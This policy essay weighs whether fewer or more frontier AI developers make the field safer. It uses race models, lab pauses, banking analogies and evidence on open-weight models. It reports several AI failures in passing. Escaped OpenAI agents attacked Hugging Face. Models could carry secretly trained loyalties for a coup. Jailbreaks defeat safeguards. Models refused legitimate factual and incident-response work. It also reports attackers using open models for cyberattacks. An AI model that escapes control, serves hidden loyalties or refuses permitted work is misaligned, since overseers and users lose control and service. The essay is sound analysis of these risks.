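2. Winning is worth se more than letting a rival win, so the expected gain is εse/μ.
3. The team wins 1/n of the time, and only then does it face the extra risk ε that it created. The expected cost is ε/n.
4. Teams stop cutting safety when the gain equals the cost, which gives s = μ/(en), or total safety if μ is at least en.

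Adding a team raises the danger because each team becomes less likely to win, and so less likely to suffer from its own safety shortcuts, while the benefit of taking them stays the same.

If teams know only their own capability, strong teams take more care, because they will probably win anyway. If everyone's capability is public, the leader's safety level, s, depends on its lead over the runner-up, Δ. The runner-up can overtake only by choosing a safety level below s − Δ, for a payoff of about s − Δ. If it lets the leader win, its payoff is (1 − e)s. The leader can therefore raise its safety level to Δ/e before the runner-up would benefit from cutting safety to overtake it.

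The table applies Armstrong and colleagues' formulas with e at 0.5.

| Whose capability a team knows | μ | Chance of disaster, two teams | Chance of disaster, five teams |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody's | 1 | 0% | 60% |
| Only its own | 1 | 56% | 72% |
| Everyone's | 1 | 42% | 67% |
| Nobody's | 6 | 0% | 0% |
| Only its own | 6 | 2.1% | 0.5% |
| Everyone's | 6 | 8.1% | 19% |

Adding teams makes the race safer when μ is high and each team knows only its own capability. In that case only weak teams take risks, and five teams are unlikely to all be weak, so a strong and careful team usually wins.

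Frontier labs can compare each other's released models on public benchmarks, so the rows where teams know everyone's capability probably fit them best. In both rows, more teams mean more danger. The number of teams, n, doesn't appear in the formula s = Δ/e, so extra teams add danger only by making it more likely that somebody is close behind the leader. The average lead is μ/(n + 1), so when μ is 1 it falls from a third with two teams to a sixth with five. If the top two are only 0.1 apart, the chance of disaster is 80 percent whether there are two teams or twenty.

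Compliance costs may therefore fail to make the race less intense, because they fall hardest on small developers, which are the least likely to be the runner-up. A rule could remove every developer from fourth place down and leave the top three racing as hard as before.

In the model, safety could also improve without any company leaving. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) adapts the model to firms that might promise to share extreme profits. Such a promise would lower e by making losing less painful. For a given lead, halving e doubles the leader's safety, up to total safety.

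The percentages come from a simplified model and aren't forecasts. The model assumes a single race in which each team chooses its level of safety once and only the winner can cause a disaster. Real labs release one AI model after another, and a lab in fifth place could also cause a disaster.

### When everyone shares the danger

Later models relax some of these assumptions. In *To regulate or not* (2019), developers compete over a series of rounds. Safe developers spend more and advance more slowly, while unsafe ones advance faster but may suffer a setback that wipes out their gains. The setback hurts nobody else, so the model fits a company that ruins its own product better than one that releases a pandemic virus.

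In some models from 2026, research creates a danger that all the firms share. A lab that speeds up gets most of the benefit but bears only part of the risk. Suppose five labs would each lose $100 billion in a disaster, and one of them is considering a shortcut that adds a 1 percent chance of it. The expected loss is $1 billion for that lab and $5 billion for all five. A single company that owned all five labs would take the full $5 billion into account. But if the disaster would cost the public $10 trillion, the expected public loss is $100 billion, and the monopolist would consider only a twentieth of that. Concentration therefore makes owners more careful, but still far less careful than the risk to the public warrants.

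*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) describes a model by Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues in which the industry puts more of a fixed pool of resources into speed when more firms divide it. Among the newer models, this one gives the most direct support for having fewer labs, although it doesn't count any resources that new entrants would add.

Fudenberg and Koh study two firms advancing toward a safety threshold that rises over time. The firms can race forever if the risk of disaster is low, but not if it is high. Having only two firms therefore doesn't guarantee restraint, and the danger of the race may matter more than the number of firms in it. Hidden capabilities also make it harder for the two firms to keep to a slower pace.

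*Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026) explains that labs use their newest models internally before releasing them, so a rival may not notice a breakthrough for months. A longer lag lets a lab that breaks a joint slowdown build a bigger lead before anyone responds. Having fewer labs doesn't shorten the lag, but evaluators inside the labs might.

*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) reports an experiment in which participants played a race game against an opponent and chose between safe and unsafe development. Those who were behind were more likely to choose unsafe development, and players also responded to their opponent's earlier choices. A game is weak evidence about companies with boards, lawyers and billions of dollars at stake. But if the pattern holds for labs, a leader's comfortable lead may make its follower more reckless, which is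 the opposite of what the 2013 model predicts. This could happen even in a market with only two labs, since one of them is usually behind.

A few closely matched labs would probably race only slightly less than many would. The models support having a clear leader more strongly than having a small industry, but a clear leader is safer only if it uses its lead to be careful.

### Two pauses

OpenAI's conduct in autumn 2026 is a rough test of that condition. The company stopped training and evaluating its most capable models on 20 September, after a research model gained limited access to the internet. The pause lasted until 1 October, according to OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*. It was the company's second training pause. Kahn (2026) reports in *OpenAI pauses training a second time after saying its AI agents escaped* that OpenAI had already upgraded its security after the Hugging Face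 attack, but that the upgrades proved insufficient.

An eleven-day pause after a repeated security failure is weak evidence about slack, because OpenAI had pressing reasons to stop however close its rivals were. A week earlier, Sam Altman had said that shifting focus to safety would have a cost but would be worth it to maintain confidence in American AI companies, according to Deccan Chronicle's *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman Voices Support for ‘Pacing’ AI Development* (2026). A company with very little slack could reason the same way, since losing the public's confidence might hurt it more than an eleven-day pause.

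Anthropic's delay is a better test because no incident forced it. On 30 November, Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, to improve the model's alignment and weight security. In the announcement, quoted in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026), he called six weeks "very substantial" because American labs are rarely more than a few months apart.

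The AI Futures Project, a nonprofit that forecasts AI progress, thinks the delay will slow AI down much less. In *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, Lifland (2026) reports that the delay postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of only 2 to 3 days in the group's model, though he suspects this estimate is slightly too low. The effect is small because Anthropic delayed one training run and kept doing research.

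Lifland expects more from another of Amodei's proposals, under which a lab would wait before using a new model to help develop its successors. Anthropic is trying a 14-day wait, and Amodei suggests the law should require 60 to 90 days. In *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, Gould and Bostock (2026) ran the same AI Futures model to estimate how long such a wait would delay superintelligence.

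| Measure | What it postpones | Estimated delay | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six-week pretraining delay | Dangerous capabilities | 2–3 days | Lifland |
| 14-day wait | Full automation of AI research | About 2 weeks | Lifland |
| 14-day wait | Automation of nearly all white-collar work | About 4 weeks | Lifland |
| 14-day wait | Superintelligence | 37 days | Gould and Bostock |
| 60-day wait | Superintelligence | 126 days | Gould and Bostock |
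| 60–90-day wait | Full automation of AI research | About 2 months | Lifland |
| 60–90-day wait | Automation of nearly all white-collar work | 3.5–5 months | Lifland |

All of these figures come from one model, so the two sources don't confirm each other. The estimates for the waiting periods also assume that labs keep observing them for as long as AI is speeding up its own development. Gould and Bostock explain that a wait has a limited effect because researchers keep using the best model they already have, which is only slightly worse than the new one.

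Amodei and Lifland could both be right about the six weeks. Anthropic may give up six weeks of sales from its next model, and it may use the time to make the weights much harder to steal, even if dangerous capabilities arrive almost as soon as they would have without the delay. But if the delay slows Anthropic's research by only a few days, it is weak evidence that a leading lab will sacrifice its position for safety.

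Neither pause shows that fewer competitors would produce more restraint. Both companies had close rivals when they paused, so competition didn't prevent short pauses, though it may have prevented longer ones. No lab has a two-year lead, so there is no such lab to compare them with.

Concentrating the American industry wouldn't create such a lead either. Amodei says American companies are rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models. If every American lab merged tomorrow, the combined company would have a lead of at most about a year. Lifland thinks making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown, and therefore probably an agreement with China. Amodei is more optimistic about what a shorter slowdown could achieve, but even the "extra year or two" he hoped for in September would use up the whole lead.

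Amodei also has an argument for keeping several labs. He believes in a "Race to the Top", in which companies copy a competitor's good safety practices. When recruits choose Anthropic because of one of these practices, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down. He says those companies almost always become more interested in the practice after hearing this from a few recruits. This is his account of his own company, and he admits that being ahead also accelerates the field. But the mechanism needs rivals, because researchers who are unhappy with a country's only lab can't pressure it by threatening to join a better one there.

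### Control by a few people

The most serious argument against concentration is that a few people might use powerful AI to take control of a country. Anyone who seizes power today needs help from many soldiers and officials, who can refuse. If AI systems could do those jobs, that check would disappear. *AI-Enabled Coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025) makes this argument and warns about AI workers loyal to one leader, loyalties secretly trained into a model, and a small group having exclusive access to the most useful capabilities.

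The number of labs matters most for exclusive access. If one company is far ahead, nobody else has a comparable system to detect or resist a plot. With several labs, more people might attempt one, but each is much less likely to succeed. Davidson and colleagues' remedies include auditing models for secret loyalties, setting rules on how labs and governments use them, and sharing capabilities among several parties. Most of these could work in a small industry, but the lab's leaders or the government would have to enforce them, and those are the people the remedies are meant to restrain.

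Nobody has attempted a coup of this kind, so the argument rests on forecasts of what AI will be able to do. Concern about many of the catastrophes that frontier safety rules address also rests on forecasts, so it would be inconsistent to take forecasts about biological weapons seriously and ignore this one.

Some people who want to slow AI down also want more companies in charge of it. Axios' *First look* (2026) describes an AI Futures Project plan to delay superintelligence until 2040 by slowing research, making labs more transparent, and spreading power across more companies and countries. Such a plan would gain time by limiting research, so it would not need to drive out competitors.

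### Shared flaws and firms too important to punish

When many businesses depend on one model, a single flaw can affect all of them at once. In July 2024 a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers and disrupted airlines, hospitals and banks on the same day. A flaw in a widely used AI model could be harder to find and fix.

Suppose every model has a 1 percent chance each year of a serious failure. If one model serves the whole economy, there is a 1 percent chance that everyone's system fails together. If ten unrelated models each serve a tenth of the economy, there is about a 10 percent chance that at least one of them fails, but almost no chance that they all do. The average damage is the same in both cases if harm rises in proportion to the number of customers affected. But ten models are safer if losing everything at once is more than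 ten times as bad as losing a tenth, which seems likely for hospitals or power grids.

But models from different companies learn from much of the same text, and their developers use similar methods. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) found that on one set of questions, when two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60 percent of the time. The larger and more accurate models made especially similar errors. Ten labs may therefore provide only as much protection as three or four independent ones.

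A concentrated industry is also harder to discipline. The accounting firm Arthur Andersen collapsed in 2002 after it was indicted over the Enron scandal, leaving only four large firms to audit most of the biggest American companies. In 2005 the Justice Department had a strong case against one of them, KPMG, over illegal tax shelters, but settled for $456 million and a deferred prosecution. Many observers thought the fear of being left with three firms had influenced the decision.

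AI regulators could face the same choice. If one of two equal suppliers has to suspend its model, the other needs twice as much computing power to serve everyone, whereas with ten equal suppliers the remaining nine would each need only 11 percent more. The government was still willing to force Anthropic's Fable 5 out of public use, but it might hesitate more if hospitals and the armed forces relied on the model and had only one alternative.

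Outside researchers also have less freedom when there are fewer labs, because the labs decide who sees their unreleased models. An evaluator who offends one of ten labs can work with the other nine, but if there were only two, the evaluator might lose access to half of them. Government staff who hoped to work in the industry later would have only two possible employers. A law that guaranteed evaluators access would fix much of this, and the need for one grows as the number of labs falls.

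### Competition and bank failures

Economists have debated a similar trade-off in banking for decades, with far more data. *Deposit Insurance, Risk, and Market Power in Banking* (Keeley, 1990) found that large American banks with more market power held more capital and had a lower risk of default. A bank that expects large profits has more to lose by failing. Keeley thought that growing competition had eroded those profits and contributed to the bank failures of the 1980s.

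Boyd and De Nicoló (2005) identified an opposing effect in *The Theory of Bank Risk Taking and Competition Revisited*. Banks with little competition charge more for loans, and borrowers who owe more interest take bigger risks to repay it. Martinez-Miera and Repullo (2010) combined the two effects in *Does Competition Reduce the Risk of Bank Failure?* Competition lowers loan rates, so fewer borrowers default, but it also leaves banks with less income from good loans to cover losses on bad ones. In their model, adding banks to a very concentrated market can make failures less likely, while adding them to an already competitive market makes failures more likely.

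International comparisons are also mixed. *Bank Concentration, Competition, and Crises* (Beck, Demirgüç-Kunt and Levine, 2006) studied 69 countries from 1980 to 1997 and found fewer crises in countries where a few banks dominated, but also in countries where regulators restricted competition less. Large banks may be safer because they lend to a wider range of customers, not because entry is difficult. In the 2008 crisis, none of Canada's few large banks failed, while Iceland's three largest all collapsed within days of each other.

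The closest parallel to a rule that entrenches incumbents comes from nineteenth-century American banking. Investors needed $50,000 in capital to found a national bank in a town of up to 6,000 people, and $100,000 in a larger town. When a census showed that a town had passed 6,000, the higher requirement applied to new banks but not to existing ones. Carlson, Correia and Luck (2022) compared such towns with slightly smaller ones in *The Effects of Banking Competition on Growth and Financial Stability*. In the smaller towns, where it was easier to found a bank, banks lent more but also took more risks and were more likely to fail. This is good evidence that protecting incumbents from new competitors can make them more cautious.

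The harmful effect that Boyd and De Nicoló describe has no obvious equivalent in AI, because paying more for a model doesn't make a customer more dangerous. The effect Keeley found might carry over, since an established lab expecting years of profit has more to lose from a disaster than a startup running out of money. But a bank's owners lose their investment when the bank fails, while a lab could keep its profits if someone stole its weights and used them in an attack two years later, because investigators might never trace the attack to the theft.

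## Safety with more frontier developers

Lawmakers can also encourage competition by exempting small developers from safety rules or helping them pay for tests. More companies could then build models near the frontier, and each would decide what to release. Many challengers publish open-weight models, so the record of open models is the best available evidence of how a larger field would affect safety. This evidence is imperfect because some open models come from giants like Amazon, and a small company can keep its weights private.

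### The most optimistic developer decides

Suppose ten developers each finish a model that could help someone make a biological weapon, and each has a 5 percent chance of wrongly deciding to release it. If their judgments are independent, the chance that all ten hold back is 0.95¹⁰, or about 60 percent. That leaves a 40 percent chance that at least one releases its model, compared with 5 percent if there were only one developer. To bring the risk back down to 5 percent, each of the ten would have to cut its own chance of error to about 0.5 percent.

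The philosophers Nick Bostrom, Thomas Douglas and Anders Sandberg named this problem the unilateralist's curse. When any member of a group can act alone, the most optimistic member decides for everyone, even if they all mean well and their estimates of the action's value are right on average.

The 40 percent figure depends heavily on the assumption that developers make mistakes independently. If all ten relied on the same flawed test and always erred together, the risk would stay at 5 percent. If half of each developer's risk came from a shared mistake, it would be about 25 percent. Developers can also learn from each other, since a company about to release a model might reconsider if it knew that the other nine had decided not to.

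Requiring all ten to agree would create the opposite problem. If each developer had a 5 percent chance of wrongly objecting to a safe model, they would block safe models 40 percent of the time. Incumbents would also have a commercial reason to object to a challenger's model.

The curse matters most for open-weight models, because people who have downloaded the weights can copy, modify and pass them on without the developer's knowledge, as *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) points out.

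### Uneven safeguards

Safety practice already varies a lot between developers. The nonprofit SaferAI gave hacking tasks and potentially dangerous biology tasks to GLM-5.2, an open-weight model that the Chinese company Z.ai released in June 2026. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* reports that GLM-5.2 refused none of them, while Claude Opus 4.7 refused so consistently that SaferAI couldn't finish the hacking benchmark. Z.ai published no safety framework for the model.

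The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI, 2026) had a more mixed view. It found that GLM-5.2 blocked fewer sensitive biology questions than American models did, but that it might resist jailbreaks (prompts that trick a model into ignoring its safeguards) better than other Chinese open models. This resistance has limited value, though, because anyone who runs the model on their own computers can get around its safeguards.

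Large companies' safeguards fail too. The Next Web also reports that the nonprofit FAR.AI found hundreds of universal jailbreaks in models from xAI and Google. Those companies can fix the models on their servers, but Z.ai cannot fix copies that other people have downloaded.

Open-weight developers sometimes take precautions too. In August, Z.ai said it would hold back the weights of its next model, GLM-5.3, for two weeks because the model was so good at finding and exploiting security flaws. According to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026), the company gave selected security partners access first.

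### How many months behind

*How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measures an open model's lag as the number of days since a publicly available closed model first matched its score on a general index. On 3 December 2026, the best open model, Kimi K3.1 Pro from China's Moonshot, was 93 days behind. The best American one, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind. Kimi had been 64 days behind when its weights came out on 4 November, and the lag grows by a day every day until a better open model appears. The lags at release since 2024 show no clear trend. Llama 3.1 405B was 71 days behind in 2024, and Kimi K3 was 95 days behind in 2026.

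The gap seems larger in hacking. In October 2026 the research group Epoch AI published Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, which bases its estimate on GLM-5.3. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) had tested two earlier models that summer. Its *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* put them four to seven months behind, compared with six to ten months for open models released between January and September 2025.

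| Ability tested | Open-weight model | Lag | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| General | Kimi K3.1 Pro | 3 months | Raschka |
| General | Amazon Ergo | 6 months | Raschka |
| General | Best at the time, average since January 2026 | 4 months | Epoch AI |
| General | GLM-5.2 | About 6 months | CAISI |
| Hacking | GLM-5.2 | About 4 months | CAISI |
| Hacking | GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro | 4–7 months | AISI |
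| Hacking | GLM-5.3 | 6–7 months | Barry |

These estimates use different tests, so the difference between AISI's figure and Barry's does not show that the gap widened over the summer. *How far behind are open models?*, an earlier comparison using 17 benchmarks, found a gap of four to six months on public benchmarks but eight to ten months on private ones. Developers may have tuned their models to the public questions. Raschka counts only closed models that were publicly available, so the labs' unreleased models may be further ahead.

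A few months can make a big difference in ability. In July 2026 the British and American institutes jointly tested Kimi K3, which was about to become the most capable open model at hacking. Their *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) covered 41 known flaws in the software that runs code inside the Chrome browser. The best closed models wrote attacks that could run arbitrary code for an average of 20 flaws, while Kimi K3 did so for none.

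Kimi K3 did better against a simulated corporate network with no active defenders. It completed an average of 17 of the 32 steps, compared with 28.5 for the best American models, and finished the whole attack in one of ten attempts. The institutes concluded that it could attack small, weakly defended networks on its own once someone had given it a way in.

AISI describes the gap between closed and open models as time for defenders to prepare. By that reasoning, rules that bind only closed models can prevent misuse of a capability only until open models match it. If that takes six months, a criminal refused by a closed model may only have to wait that long to get the same help from an open one.

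### Attacks with cheap open models

Criminals are already using open models. On 24 November, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) reported "a marked rise" since September in attacks assisted by AI. Martin (2026) explains in *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks* that attackers combined software frameworks originally designed for testing an organization's defenses with "cheap, capable open models or illegal API resellers", meaning people who sell unauthorized access to hosted models. The NCSC did not say how many attacks used open models and how many used resellers, so its account doesn't show how many would have happened without open weights.

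Open models are cheaper to run. AISI estimated that, at advertised prices, one long attempt at the simulated network attack cost about $85 with Claude Opus 4.5 or 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, which did not get as far.

The NCSC said that the attackers exploited no new weaknesses, and that good security practice could prevent "nearly everything" it had seen. The attacks were also easy to detect, though future tools might be stealthier. This suggests that open models have so far made familiar attacks faster and cheaper without enabling new kinds. But many organizations don't follow good practice, and SaferAI's Henry Papadatos points out that a hospital can't adapt as quickly as a ransomware gang, which can change its tactics in a week.

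Good practice also has limits. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* summarizes an experiment in which GLM-5.3 turned security fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks for roughly $1,000 each. The fixes were public but had not yet reached users as an update, so even a user who installed every update on the day it came out would have been exposed.

The evidence on biological weapons is thinner. According to *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy*, an open model that OpenAI released in August 2025 scored only 1.2 percentage points below the company's best closed model at the time on a test of practical biology knowledge and troubleshooting. Open models from DeepSeek and Moonshot did about as well. A lag measured in hacking may therefore be a poor guide to the lag in biology, though answering questions is much easier than making a weapon.

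### What defenders and researchers gain

The best example of an open model helping defenders is Hugging Face's investigation of a July 2026 break-in by escaped OpenAI agents. Investigators needed to analyze more than 17,000 recorded events. They first tried leading hosted models, but safeguards blocked the work because it involved real attack commands. They then ran the open model GLM-5.2 on their own servers and finished in hours what would usually take days, according to Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026). Using their own servers also kept the stolen credentials in the records from leaving the company.

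Hugging Face's business includes hosting open models, so it has an interest in telling this story. Still, it said the experience was not an argument against safeguards on hosted models. The labs could have solved much of the problem by giving verified investigators a version with fewer restrictions, but an organization under attack may not have time to apply for access.

Defenders overall may gain less from AI than attackers. According to Martin (2026), in *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders*, David Chismon of the NCSC warned in September that defenders cannot yet use AI as freely as attackers. An attacker's agent can fail a thousand times with little consequence, while a defender's agent can do real damage by shutting down the wrong server.

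Open weights also allow outside safety research that is impossible through a chat window. AISI's Model Transparency team depends on them for some of its work. In 2025, researchers from EleutherAI and AISI removed text about dangerous biology from the training data of models with 6.9 billion parameters. The models resisted up to 10,000 steps of further training meant to restore that knowledge, and they lost no measurable ability in unrelated subjects. They could still use dangerous information if someone supplied it in the prompt. Safeguards like this could survive the release of a model's weights, although nobody has shown that they would work as well in frontier models.

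Rivals can expose each other's failures as well. OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's public models in 2025. Anthropic found GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 more willing than its own models to help with simulated misuse. OpenAI found that Claude models declined to answer up to 70 percent of questions in a test of factual accuracy. Such testing needs only two labs, but a third or fourth would make it harder for rivals to agree to keep quiet about each other's problems.

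More developers may also try more methods, some of which could be safer. But models from different companies already share many errors, and some challengers may be copying the leaders. Axios' *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat* (2026) reports that the security firm Graphistry suggested Z.ai had trained GLM-5.2 on the outputs of GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8. If so, GLM-5.2 gave customers another supplier but didn't add much diversity.

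### Who a delay holds back

Whether withholding a model helps depends on who would find a substitute anyway. *Who Does Withholding Delay?* (Commey, 2026) models this by assuming that each group finds a substitute at a random time, at an average rate of λ per year. An attacker might steal the weights, buy resold access or use a foreign model. The chance that a group still has no substitute after t years is e^(−λt), so releasing the model today raises the group's chance of having the capability at that point by the same amount.

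Commey's baseline rates are 0.95 a year for sophisticated attackers, such as state agencies, and 0.70 for defenders. Opportunistic attackers have almost no other way to get the capability. After one year, the formula gives:

| Group | Chance of having a substitute anyway | Added by releasing the model |
|---|---|---|
| Sophisticated attackers | 61% | 39 points |
| Defenders | 50% | 50 points |
| Opportunistic attackers | About 0% | About 100 points |

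Commey assumes, without measurements, that release helps amateurs most, defenders less and spies least. Commey finds that any of four policies, from permanent restriction to immediate release with few safeguards, can be best under some assumptions. Permanent restriction looks better if amateurs could do catastrophic harm, and release looks better if the main threat is a state that already has the capability.

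Under one of the four policies, a developer gives selected defenders the model first and releases it to everyone later, as Z.ai planned with GLM-5.3. If those defenders take a month on average to put protections in place, a two-week head start gives a defender a 36 percent chance of finishing before sophisticated attackers find a substitute (at Commey's rate) or the developer releases the weights. A 90-day head start raises that to 89 percent. So Z.ai was right to delay the wider release, but the delay was probably too short for most defenders.

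### When activity moves to exempt developers

A rule that binds only some companies can move the danger to others. After 1906, some owners of sick cattle sent them to slaughterhouses without federal inspectors. Similarly, people who want to use AI to cause harm are the most likely to leave a developer whose safeguards work.

But criminals who switch models may have to accept a worse tool. Suppose 1,000 criminals use a closed model, and better safeguards stop it from helping 900 of them. If 600 of the 900 switch to an open model that is 70 percent as useful, the total harm falls by 48 percent. If all 900 switch to one that is equally good, the total harm does not fall. How much the incumbents' safeguards reduce harm therefore depends largely on how much less useful open models are than closed ones.

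Development could also move to exempt developers, which matters more for accidents and loss of control. Suppose a rule cuts the yearly chance of disaster from frontier development from 2 percent to 1 percent, but the chance would be 3 percent if all the work moved. If the risk rises in proportion to the share of work that moves, the rule increases the risk only if more than half the work moves.

The current American duties are unlikely to cause such a move, since they would cost a well-funded challenger perhaps a third of a percent of its spending. A challenger would have more reason to leave if it needed a licence that took months to get. Foreign developers also have reasons to keep building that don't depend on American rules. *Beyond the Binary* (2026) notes that Mistral presents open models as a way for France to gain sovereignty in AI. Foreign progress that follows a new American law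 is displacement only if it would not have happened without the law.

Strict American rules could even slow some foreign developers. If Graphistry is right that Z.ai learned from American models, holding back those models would give Z.ai less to copy. Developers that don't copy American models would be unaffected and could catch up.

David Sacks draws a different conclusion from foreign competition. SiliconANGLE (2026) quotes him as saying there is "no reason to limit American models on tasks that Chinese models handle without issue". He has a point about capabilities that anyone can already download. But if regulators always took the best available model as their baseline, they would never have grounds to stop one that was only slightly more dangerous, and each reckless release would justify the next.

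Governments can at least test foreign models quickly. A former State Department official writes in Just Security that CAISI tested the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 within a week of its release, but the results then stayed inside the Commerce Department for months. The British and American institutes published their results on Kimi K3 a week after Moonshot released it and before its weights were due to come out. A government that finds a serious danger can't stop people abroad from downloading the model, but it can warn likely targets and regulate the domestic companies that host it.

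### Exempting the small or covering the dangerous

An exemption for small developers is easy to apply, because a company knows its own revenue. It also protects many startups whose models pose no serious threat. But a company's size is a poor guide to how dangerous its models are. noze's *GLM-5.3* (2026) reports that Z.ai said GLM-5.3 used the same base model as GLM-5.2 and that all its gains came from later training. A developer's model could therefore gain a worrying new ability without the company becoming noticeably bigger.

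The alternative is to cover any developer whose model has dangerous capabilities. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) recognizes that open weights can help safety research, but calls for thorough testing before release if a model might help create weapons of mass destruction. Ball and Ramakrishnan warned that a rule like this could discourage developers from looking for dangerous capabilities. An outside body would therefore have to do some of the testing.

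Cheap screening could keep the cost of testing down. Suppose small developers release 200 models a year, ten of which are dangerous. Fully testing all of them would cost $220 million, at the $1.1 million per model estimated earlier. If a public body instead screened all 200 for $50,000 each and sent the 15 most worrying for full tests, the total would be $26.5 million, and the developers of the other 185 would pay nothing. Even if the screening missed two of the ten dangerous models, it would catch eight that an exemption would have let through.

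Screening open models is harder than screening hosted ones because users can improve them after release. AISI thinks its own tests slightly underestimate what open models can do because it did not try every way of improving their results. Testers would need to retrain a model as an attacker might and leave a margin for later improvements. With that margin, screening would also flag some harmless models, mostly from challengers just behind the leaders. Those challengers do the most to keep the incumbents' prices down.

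For these challengers, the consequences of failing the test matter more than its price. A law that banned any sale of a model that failed would remove a competitor. If the law delayed only the release of the weights, the developer could sell access from its own servers in the meantime. It would lose customers who need to run the model privately, as Hugging Face did in July, but the incumbents would still have a rival.
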